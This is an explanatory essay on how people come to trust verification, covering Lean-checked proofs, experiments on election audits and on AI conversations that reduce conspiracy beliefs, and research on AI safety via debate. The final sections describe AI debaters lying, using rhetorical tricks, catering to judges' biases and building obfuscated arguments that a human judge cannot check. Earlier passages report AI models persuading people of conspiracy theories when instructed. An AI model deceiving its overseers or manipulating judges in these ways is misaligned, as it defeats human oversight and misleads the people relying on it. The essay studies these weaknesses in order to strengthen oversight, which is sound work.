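In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) made such a comparison with the help of two AI agents, one of which challenged the other's findings. The final theorem matches Fermat's, but some intermediate results are less general than the published versions and cover only the special curves used in the proof. The Lean code also defines a "modular" curve differently from the source it follows, and Asher could not find code connecting the two definitions. None of these differences turned out to be an error, but a mathematician who wants to use one of the general theorems cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

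The Riemann proof avoided this kind of confusion because Alpöge had not published a written argument to compare with the code.

### Is a certificate enough?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects to treating a theorem as settled because Lean has accepted it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority." He would not say that he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. His example is that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Someone who tries to picture a third crossing will fail and see from the attempt why the claim is true, but learning that a kernel accepted a proof gives no similar insight.

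Friedman is right that most mathematicians have only a report that Alpöge's proof passed. But few people who use a theorem with a long proof have checked that proof themselves. Doubters can also test a Lean proof more easily than most, by running it through another kernel or writing their own.

Hales, by contrast, cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. He had learned from his proof of the Kepler conjecture that a certificate can serve that purpose better than a human reading. He also reassures people who worry that Lean uses type theory instead of the set theory they learned. Work from 1997 showed that each theory can represent the other, if one adds some further assumptions to set theory.

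De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should also be intelligible, and that mathematicians should be able to share and discuss its ideas. Such a proof, they argue, gives each reader a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. Their argument resembles the one De Millo and colleagues made in 1979, but it concerns what proofs are for, and it would still apply if every proof checker's kernel were perfect.

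In his response, Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from November 20 by how "digested" they were, according to Torres. He put a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow first, a readable but incomplete account of a Navier–Stokes result second, and the Riemann proof, which was available only in Lean, last. On this view, the Riemann proof can be correct even though most of the work of understanding it remains.

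As part of that work, Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the proof, although the November 22 draft still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. An earlier result suggests that such efforts can succeed. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering."

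Buzzard agrees that certifying a proof is different from explaining it. He had been 99.9 percent sure of Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic formalized it, and Xena says that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing." He is continuing his own project on the theorem, partly to produce a document in which people can explore the modern proof. But he also expects machines to expose gaps in the human literature, because papers sometimes rely on results that are supposedly "known to the experts." Readers who can follow such a paper may not notice that part of its argument is missing.

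How much of a proof a mathematician needs to understand depends on the purpose. Thousands of results assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians who wanted to rely on them needed to know only that it was true, which the certificate showed. But anyone who wants to extend Alpöge's method to other problems needs to know how it works.

### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement also started what De Toffoli and Duede call a "heated dispute" about how much human mathematicians and AI had each contributed. Lean could not settle it, because the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, regardless of where the idea came from. The relevant evidence would be dated drafts, messages between the participants and records of what they asked the AI systems to do. The same is true of the Riemann proof, where Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea.

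## Experiments on what changes distrustful people's minds

The mathematicians who accepted Alpöge's proof already trusted Lean, but many Americans and Estonians who doubted their elections did not trust the officials in charge. Researchers can't rerun those elections with different auditors to see who would have changed their minds, but they can give randomly chosen groups different information and compare what the groups believe afterward. In most of these experiments, distrustful people's beliefs shift in the direction the evidence supports, though usually not enough for them to change sides.

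### What people want from an audit

*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports two main experiments that the polling firm YouGov ran with 2,000 Americans. In the first, everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race, and the control group read nothing else. Another group also read that audits had not changed the outcome. Two more groups read all of this and the largest error that any state's audit had found, which was 0.02 percent of the vote total for one group and 1 percent for the other.

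Simply stating that audits had confirmed the outcome made no measurable difference. Confidence that the right candidate had won rose by 0.060, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, when the message included the 0.02 percent figure, and by 0.055 when it included the 1 percent figure. None of the messages significantly changed confidence that the election was secure. In the control group, Democrats were about 0.45 more confident than Republicans that the right candidate had won, so the largest effect of any message was less than a seventh of the gap between the parties.

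In the second experiment, respondents compared pairs of imaginary counties with randomly varied audits and chose the one whose results they trusted more. The table shows the change in a county's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

| Feature of the county's election or audit | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results posted publicly, instead of kept private | +22 | +24 | +23 |
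| 10 percent of ballots checked, instead of 1 percent | +15 | +12 | +18 |
| Outside contractor, instead of local officials | +3 | −5 | +12 |
| Discrepancy of 100 ballots, instead of none | +1 | −4 | +7 |
| Republican winner, instead of a Democrat | −2 | −14 | +15 |

Publishing the results helped more than anything else, and it mattered more to partisans than which party had won. The number of miscounted ballots hardly mattered overall, but respondents did care about errors that were large compared with the margin. When a candidate had won by 1,000 votes, they were clearly less confident after an audit found a discrepancy of 500 votes than after one found 10.

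A small admitted error is some evidence of honesty, because a dishonest auditor would probably report a perfect count. Admitting one could therefore raise confidence, which may explain why Republicans slightly preferred a county whose audit had found 100 miscounted ballots. That preference could also be chance, since the researchers made many comparisons.

Republicans liked having outside contractors do the checking, and Democrats distrusted them. Jaffe and colleagues think this was because of the Cyber Ninjas review in Arizona and a similar one in Wisconsin. Gerenday (2022), in *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results*, found that audits, especially partisan ones, could lower confidence among Democrats and people whose candidate had won. Gerenday suggests that after Arizona, some voters saw an audit as a way for losers to overturn a result.

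According to Loffredo's summary, a version of the Jaffe study forthcoming in *Public Opinion Quarterly* concludes that audits increase trust. The first experiment supports this only weakly, and the second can't test it because every county in it had an audit.

### How many ballots seem enough

A well-designed audit may need to check very few ballots, which saves money but can make the audit look unconvincing. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) described an imaginary election with about 3 million voters to 105 Americans. They explained that officials would check a random sample of ballots by hand, and asked whether this would strengthen confidence in the result. They then gave the number of ballots to be checked, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 depending on the margin, said that the auditors were 99 percent certain of the outcome, and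 asked again.

| Said the audit would strengthen their confidence | Before seeing the number | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 participants | 70% | 44% |
| 50 Democrats | 66% | 50% |
| 23 Republicans | 87% | 39% |
| 21 independents | 67% | 38% |

A third of the participants changed their answer from positive to negative. Nearly all of those whose final answer was negative said the sample was too small. Before they learned the sample size, the median participant thought auditors should check 6.9 percent of the ballots, or roughly 200,000.

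Part of this is a statistical mistake, since the sample size an audit needs hardly depends on the number of voters. But a few participants also doubted that officials would draw the sample honestly, and the 99 percent figure does not address that worry. Participants said they would be more confident if the number of ballots checked came from a published scientific method, independent experts or an agreement among all the parties, which would include people with strong reason to object.

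The sample was small, young and well educated, and no comparison group saw a larger number of ballots. Still, the preference for checking 10 percent of ballots in the Jaffe study is consistent with this result. Dalela and colleagues suggest checking more ballots than the mathematics requires, which would increase confidence rather than accuracy.

Verified Voting (2025), a group that campaigns for these audits, reports that 61 percent of voters wanted them in their state after learning about them, while 14 percent did not. This result is compatible with Dalela's, because people can like the idea of an audit until they hear how few ballots it checks.

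### Showing people the process

*Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, a report by The Elections Group, describes an experiment from late 2024. Researchers working with the group showed more than 6,000 Americans a one-page graphic about either one jurisdiction's real audit or, for comparison, recycling. All the audit graphics raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections. The graphic that explained the process in simple steps raised it most, and the one that gave only the results raised it least. Independents responded more than Democrats or Republicans.

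The effect did not extend to elections in the viewers' own towns or states, or in the country as a whole. This is reasonable, since an audit of one county is little evidence about another. A doubter would therefore need to hear about many audits before trusting a national result.

In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) gave Florida voters either an interactive website with audit results and ballot images from Leon County or their own county's standard audit report. The two survey samples totaled 2,439 people. Case and colleagues conclude that seeing an audit can raise confidence, that the format matters and that the interactive version shows promise. Such a site lets people check the ballot images for themselves, but they still have to trust that the images are complete and genuine.

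### Conversations with AI about conspiracy theories

Conversation has produced larger changes of mind. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. One group then had a three-round written conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against each person's theory using that person's own evidence. A control group discussed something unrelated.

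The conversations with the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent on average, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. In the first of the two experiments, the effect persisted when participants answered again after ten days and after two months. The conversations also slightly weakened belief in other conspiracy theories. Scimex's *Expert Reaction* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims as true and the rest as misleading.

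*Science*, which had published the paper, later warned readers about errors in the data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis had not screened participants as the paper described, and that a programming error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the main results are the same. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own.

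A 20 percent reduction still leaves many people believing the theory. Someone who starts at 80 out of 100 ends at 64. Belief ratings are only a rough guide to a person's probabilities, but if these were probabilities, the conversation would have had a likelihood ratio of about 2.25 against the theory. A pass from a checker has a similar ratio when the judge thinks the checker is only 50 percent likely to be sound.

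*Dialogues on Democracy* comes closest to the dispute in Georgia. It tested AI fact-checking before the 2024 election in two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in 2020, and conversations tailored to their beliefs reduced those beliefs. In the thesis *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, however, most participants' views barely changed. The thesis also reports that ChatGPT drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so its participants may have received weaker arguments.

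### Whether the facts or the source did the work

Costello's participants might have been persuaded by the facts, by the AI's patience or by the idea that a machine has no political side. *Just the facts* reports an experiment that tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to very old prejudices and attributed the effect to facts.

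In an experiment described in Dolan's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025), talking to an AI reduced participants' belief in conspiracies whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a person. The experiment had nearly 1,000 participants, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. In the original experiment, the conversations also reduced belief among people who strongly distrusted AI, as Nieman Lab reported in *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024).

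This seems to conflict with the audit experiments, where people cared a lot about who did the checking. One likely reason is that people have to trust the auditor to believe an audit result, while an argument gives them reasons they can compare with what they already know. A person who thinks jet fuel can't melt steel may recognize, once someone points it out, that steel weakens long before it melts. Another possible reason is that neither the AI nor the imagined human had a stake in the dispute. People can distrust AI in general without believing that this AI works for the people they think stole the election. These comparisons don't show how well the conversations would work if the AI belonged to the accused officials.

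False claims can persuade people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told AI models to argue for conspiracy theories, and participants' belief in those theories rose. Participants rated the misleading AI more favorably than the one that argued against the theories. They had little means of checking what either AI said, so they may have been responding to how well-informed it sounded.

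Some results favored the truth. Conversations against conspiracy theories were more likely to cause very large changes of belief than conversations promoting them. After an immediate correction, misled participants typically believed the theory less than they had at the start. The AI also sometimes refused to promote the false theory, and one model refused in most cases. But a liar has no reason to use a model that refuses or to follow the lie with a correction.

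Political persuasion shows a similar pattern. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports experiments in four settings, including Poland's 2025 presidential election. Conversations with AI shifted support for candidates, mainly by offering relevant facts and evidence, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, but these were no more persuasive than accurate ones. That is mildly reassuring, although inaccurate claims can still do damage if they are equally persuasive.

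### Do corrections backfire?

The pessimistic view of evidence comes largely from one experiment. In *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), students read a mock news story with a quote from President George W. Bush suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added that an official report had found no such stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. If this "backfire effect" were common, giving doubters more evidence would be counterproductive.

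The backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it targets, appears to be rare. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections with more than 10,100 people on 52 politically charged issues on which backfire seemed likely, and found none that reliably caused it. Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter for *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), which tested corrections of claims Trump made in the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs about the facts became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change.

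In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues from experiments on a range of policies that people who start on opposite sides usually move in the same direction, and by similar small amounts, when they receive the same information. Coppock limits this claim to persuasive information, because telling people which side their own group is on can still push their opinions further apart.

Coppock's finding can explain how evidence persuades people without ending their disagreement. Suppose 90 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans trust an election, and good evidence raises each figure by five points. Both parties have responded sensibly, but they are still 60 points apart.

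Two judges can rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence if one of them distrusts the checker enough, but Coppock's results suggest that this seldom happens in survey experiments. Most messages in these experiments come from researchers or unnamed writers, whom few participants have reason to see as enemies.

### Explaining the safeguards in advance

Election officials can also explain how they protect the vote before anyone disputes the result. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that accurate information raised Republicans' confidence in the 2020 and 2024 elections, and in American elections generally, by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, which is unusually large. If confidence follows a bell curve, the average Republican who received the information would be more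 confident than 73 to 79 percent of those who did not. Highly engaged Republicans responded about as strongly. The effects were still present two weeks later, after Trump had won.

Other effects have been smaller. *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026) tested two videos in which Stephen Richer, then the Republican recorder of Maricopa County, explained how the county counted ballots. One was a television interview, and the other was an advertisement with nearly the same wording. Each of 4,538 Americans watched one of these videos or a car commercial. Both videos raised trust in Maricopa's count by about 0.27 on a 1-to-4 scale, with only small differences between the parties. They had almost no effect on trust in other elections.

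Visiting an election office may raise trust more. Prather and Kousser, in *Can election facility tours increase trust in elections?*, surveyed about 200 people before and after a two-hour tour of Maricopa's election offices. Republicans' average trust in the county's elections rose from 3.09 to 3.53, while Democrats' rose from 3.95 to 4.00. If the scale ended at 4, as in the research group's other studies, Democrats' average had almost no room to rise. But the study had no comparison group, and the participants had chosen to take a tour. People who would refuse an invitation from the county might react differently.

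More detail does not necessarily increase trust. In *Should public information campaigns use videos or posters to increase trust*, Boudreau, Kousser and Uribe tested two videos about elections in Contra Costa County, California. A short one called "We Checked It 4 Times" described a few protections, and a longer one went on to list 46 more. The short video raised trust more. Three posters they also tested had no effect. The longer list contains more evidence, but viewers may remember less of it, or may wonder why an election needs so many safeguards.

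Explanations can also prevent suspicion of ordinary events. In an experiment described in UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections*, people became less trusting after learning that Arizona had taken several days to count its votes. Trust did not fall when officials explained beforehand that slow counting was normal and included security checks. Estonia's officials did not give such an explanation before the late results of 2023.

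Before the 2022 midterms, Cao and Athey sent voters a message stressing that both parties oversee elections (*Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, 2024). The message raised trust but lowered turnout, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that people who trust an election may feel less need to vote in it.

### Why the disputes lasted anyway

Even if evidence usually persuades people a little, three counts in Georgia may have seemed to change few minds partly because polls can miss small changes. A Republican who went from 80 to 64 percent sure that the election was stolen would give a yes-or-no poll the same answer both times.

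*Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* (Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues, 2023) cites polls in which the share of Republicans who said there was solid evidence that Biden had not won legitimately fell from 54 percent to 33, while the share who said they had only a suspicion rose from 15 percent to 30. The total who doubted his win fell only from 69 percent to 63. Many doubters seem to have stopped claiming to have proof but kept their conclusion. The polls can't show whether the counts and audits caused this or the claims faded with time.

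Survey experiments also ensure that people see the message. The firms that ran Boudreau's surveys paid participants between $1.50 and $3.86, and the researchers checked that participants had watched the videos. In ordinary life, someone who distrusts the county can ignore its advertisements. If a message cuts belief by 20 percent but reaches only one doubter in ten, average belief among doubters falls by 2 percent.

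Political leaders also keep contesting election results. *Effects of unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud on confidence in elections* describes an experiment after the 2018 midterms in which reading politicians' unsupported claims of fraud lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore it.

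Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, in *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, got a better result by putting the official explanation first. Viewers who saw a federal video about election security and then a video of Trump alleging fraud ended up more trusting than the control group. A week later, neither video had any detectable effect. Whoever repeats the message more often may therefore have the advantage. Trump has been repeating his since 2020, and no public campaign has yet matched that repetition. The effects of the AI conversations lasted longer, possibly because the conversations addressed each person's own reasons.

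Real events also move confidence much further than most messages do. States United, in *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections*, attributes Republicans' jump in confidence after Trump's 2024 win, and a smaller drop among Democrats, partly to winning and losing and partly to changes in how public officials talked about elections. Republicans' increase did not last. UC San Diego's *Trust in Elections Declines across Party Lines Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that 77 percent of Americans were confident in the national count just after the 2024 election, but in the winter of 2025–26 only 60 percent expected an accurate count in the 2026 midterms. Confidence had fallen by 17 points among Republicans and 13 among Democrats.

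Famous disputes are a misleading sample of how well evidence persuades. If 990 of 1,000 audits satisfy enough people to prevent a lasting argument, journalists and researchers will study the other ten, and anyone who reads only about those will conclude that audits never persuade. The experiments have the opposite weakness, because they mostly test people who are willing to listen, on questions that no one is currently fighting over.

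## AI debate before judges with opposed beliefs

The researchers who used AI models to weaken belief in conspiracy theories were confident the theories were false, so they could tell the models which side to argue. But people overseeing an advanced AI system may need to know whether its plan is safe, or whether its code contains a hidden flaw, when nobody on their side can work out the answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who decides which one won. The developers train both systems to win.

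Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Consultancy represents the situation of someone with one expert adviser and no way to tell whether the adviser is honest.

### Settling a long argument by checking one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the problem of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge can add, and can test whether a single small number is prime, but cannot do the whole count. So Alice has to divide the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until they reach a single number.

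| Range | Alice's count | Her count for the first half | Her count for the second half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could not avoid this, because her two counts had to add up to the previous one, so a false total always left a false count in one half. If she had said six and kept telling the truth, Bob would have had no error to expose. For a range of a trillion numbers, the judge would need only about 40 rounds of addition and one test.

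Arguments in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that writes a large change to a program while a second system reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library of existing code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

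In theory, debate makes a weak judge very powerful. A judge who can only check a finished solution can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. When two debaters competed to choose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

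### What the judge has to get right

The proposal depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call central: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This holds only if the opponent can find the lie and wants to expose it, and the judge recognizes the lie when the debate reaches it. The debate's last step must also concern something that neither debater can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. A judge who believed that someone had forged the library's version number would be in much the same position.

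Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments on people could show whether human judges are good enough. They expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to listen might learn about the bias from one of the debaters and correct it, but a judge who welcomes any argument for a favorite conclusion would reward the debater who supplied one, and training would then make debaters better at telling judges what they want to hear. They thought there might be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it makes things worse, but they did not know which side most people fall on.

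In one of their informal trials, people debated theoretical computer science before a layperson, who chose the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater did not notice the misunderstanding and so never corrected it.

### Mainstream and skeptical judges of COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected 68 judges from 650 candidates for their opposed beliefs about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half held skeptical ones. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies about claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature.

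The judge first said whether a claim was true and rated their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied. The judge could question either copy. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. After either format, the judge answered again.

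| Percent of answers correct | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy. This advantage was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 among skeptics, and the skeptics' result was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy misled them, while it seemed to help skeptics.

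Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who began with the right answer gave it up 51 percent of the time when the consultant argued against it. In a debate, one side always defended the right answer.

Debate was better at protecting correct beliefs than at changing firmly held wrong ones. Among judges who were at least 70 percent confident and right at the start, 13.1 percent ended up wrong after a debate and 26.7 percent after a consultancy. Among equally confident judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 33.3 percent and consultancy 41.9 percent. The difference in corrections could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that an opposing voice helps with the people who are hardest to persuade. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids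 Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 percent.

These judges were skeptical about subjects such as masks and vaccines, but they had no particular reason to think that GPT-4o or the researchers running it wanted to deceive them. Many doubters in Georgia, by contrast, suspected the officials who reported the count. The judges' beliefs also had little to do with many of the individual claims. For example, someone who distrusts all masks could still accept that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Before the debates, skeptics were only about 2 points less accurate than mainstream judges.

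The study shows that people with unorthodox views can learn from two AI systems debating evidence. It doesn't show what would happen if a judge thought scientific journals were corrupt, since both debaters would then be quoting sources the judge rejects.

### Earlier experiments, and the need for competent liars

In the first experiments with human judges, in 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions more accurately. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results: debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar setup in 2024, and Rahman and colleagues report that non-expert human judges reached 88 percent accuracy.

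*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of debate's successes come from settings like these, where the judge's disadvantage is artificial. A judge who has not read a story can settle a dispute about it by looking at a quotation, but someone overseeing a highly capable AI system might have all the documents and still not understand them.

A group at New York University tried to create that kind of gap by asking five people who could not program to judge debates about what a piece of code would output. The group dropped the project after two small pilots because the AI models lied unconvincingly. One defended a wrong answer by claiming that 14 is less than 5. Another, assigned to argue that the text "Hello world" contained a sentence starting with "I," claimed that it did so metaphorically. An experiment can show that debate protects people from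 deception only if the lies would succeed without debate. These judges did well even in consultancies, where nobody was present to expose the lie, so their success was little evidence that debate had helped.

### Human judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges across five experiments, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for every debater and consultant. The questions concerned ten developments in science and technology that many people have not heard of or misunderstand. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed is likely to believe a false statement about how the United States regulated them. About half the judges started with a wrong general belief of this kind.

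| Percent of answers correct | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General belief correct | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| General belief wrong | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| All judges | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant. About 21 percent of the judges moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and 4 percent moved the other way. Consultancy changed more judges' minds, about 43 percent compared with 25 percent for debate, but about equally in both directions. It also raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate.

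The result is encouraging but modest. Judges who began with a wrong general belief were still right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two answers. Only 92 people took part in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition, so the 9-point gap in their final accuracy could be due to chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower and so had more mistakes to correct. Few people care much whether supersonic airliners existed, so most of these wrong beliefs were probably easier to give up than a belief that an election was stolen.

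Combining judges' votes improved accuracy. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and counted each group's majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another produced no measurable further improvement.

AI judges, which would be cheaper than people, had mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite significant. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) for the finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even an excellent AI judge would do little to persuade a distrustful person, whose only evidence would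 be one AI's verdict on another AI's argument.

The other large study of 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al.), tested whether style can outweigh substance. Each of its 369 participants judged one AI debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to influence how participants interpreted the rest. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong.

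The estimate may be somewhat high for ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one of six AI models. Even so, the tricks were crude, and nobody had tailored them to each judge. Only 30 percent of participants could say which side had used one. Those who could were less likely to choose that side, so a warning from the opponent might help.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each of the four stories, so some of this gap may reflect which stories were easier. The two figures imply an overall accuracy of about 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, against 46 percent for those who relied on things like motive. People who look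 for claims they can check may simply be better judges, or this may be a habit that others could learn.

Tricks aimed at a particular judge could be more effective. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the supersonic-aircraft experiment, found that AI models that could choose a side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's supposed views, even when it conflicted with the models' own. If developers trained debaters on the verdicts of judges who shared a prejudice, both debaters would have a reason to cater to it.

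### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Even an unbiased judge can fail if the honest debater can't locate the lie. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this problem obfuscated arguments and had no fix for it. They found it while testing debates between people about physics, after they had dealt with several simpler tricks. For example, to stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, their rules for AI debates let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that had made it.

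Their simplest example is about factoring. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. Bob knows she is wrong, because there are quick tests that show a number has factors without finding them. Alice offers this argument:

1. The number has no factor in the lower part of the range where one could be.
2. It has no factor in the upper part.
3. So it is prime.

One of the first two statements must be false, but Bob cannot tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a number this large. If he guesses, he has perhaps an even chance of choosing the false half. Alice then divides the half he chose in two, and he has to guess again. After ten rounds, the chance that he has chosen the false half every time is about one in a thousand.

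An honest critic could tell the judge that he is sure a long argument contains a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, a randomly chosen step will pass a check 999 times out of 1,000, and if the argument is sound, it will always pass. One successful check therefore favors soundness by a likelihood ratio of about 1.001, which is almost no evidence.

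Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and ignore arguments that depend on it. They were more worried that they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. The liar repeatedly picks a substantial claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, ten such claims will almost certainly include a false one, which the liar can use to reach the desired conclusion without needing to know which claim is false.

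Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a partial solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the critic, now gives each a probability instead of having to pick out the false one. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each half of Alice's argument a probability of 50 percent. He knows that one of the halves is false, so he also rejects her conclusion. To defend it, Alice would have to say which of the two probabilities is too low, but she does not know where the factors are either, so she will be wrong half the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has.

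Some true claims will lose under this method. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which must be true. If Bob gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true, and the possible errors are independent, the conclusion has only a 37 percent chance of being true. No single rating looks unreasonable enough for Alice to attack. An honest Alice is therefore guaranteed to win only if she can find what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on such small changes in the ratings. When she can't, the debate rejects her claim, which is the safer mistake if the claim is that an AI system can be trusted.

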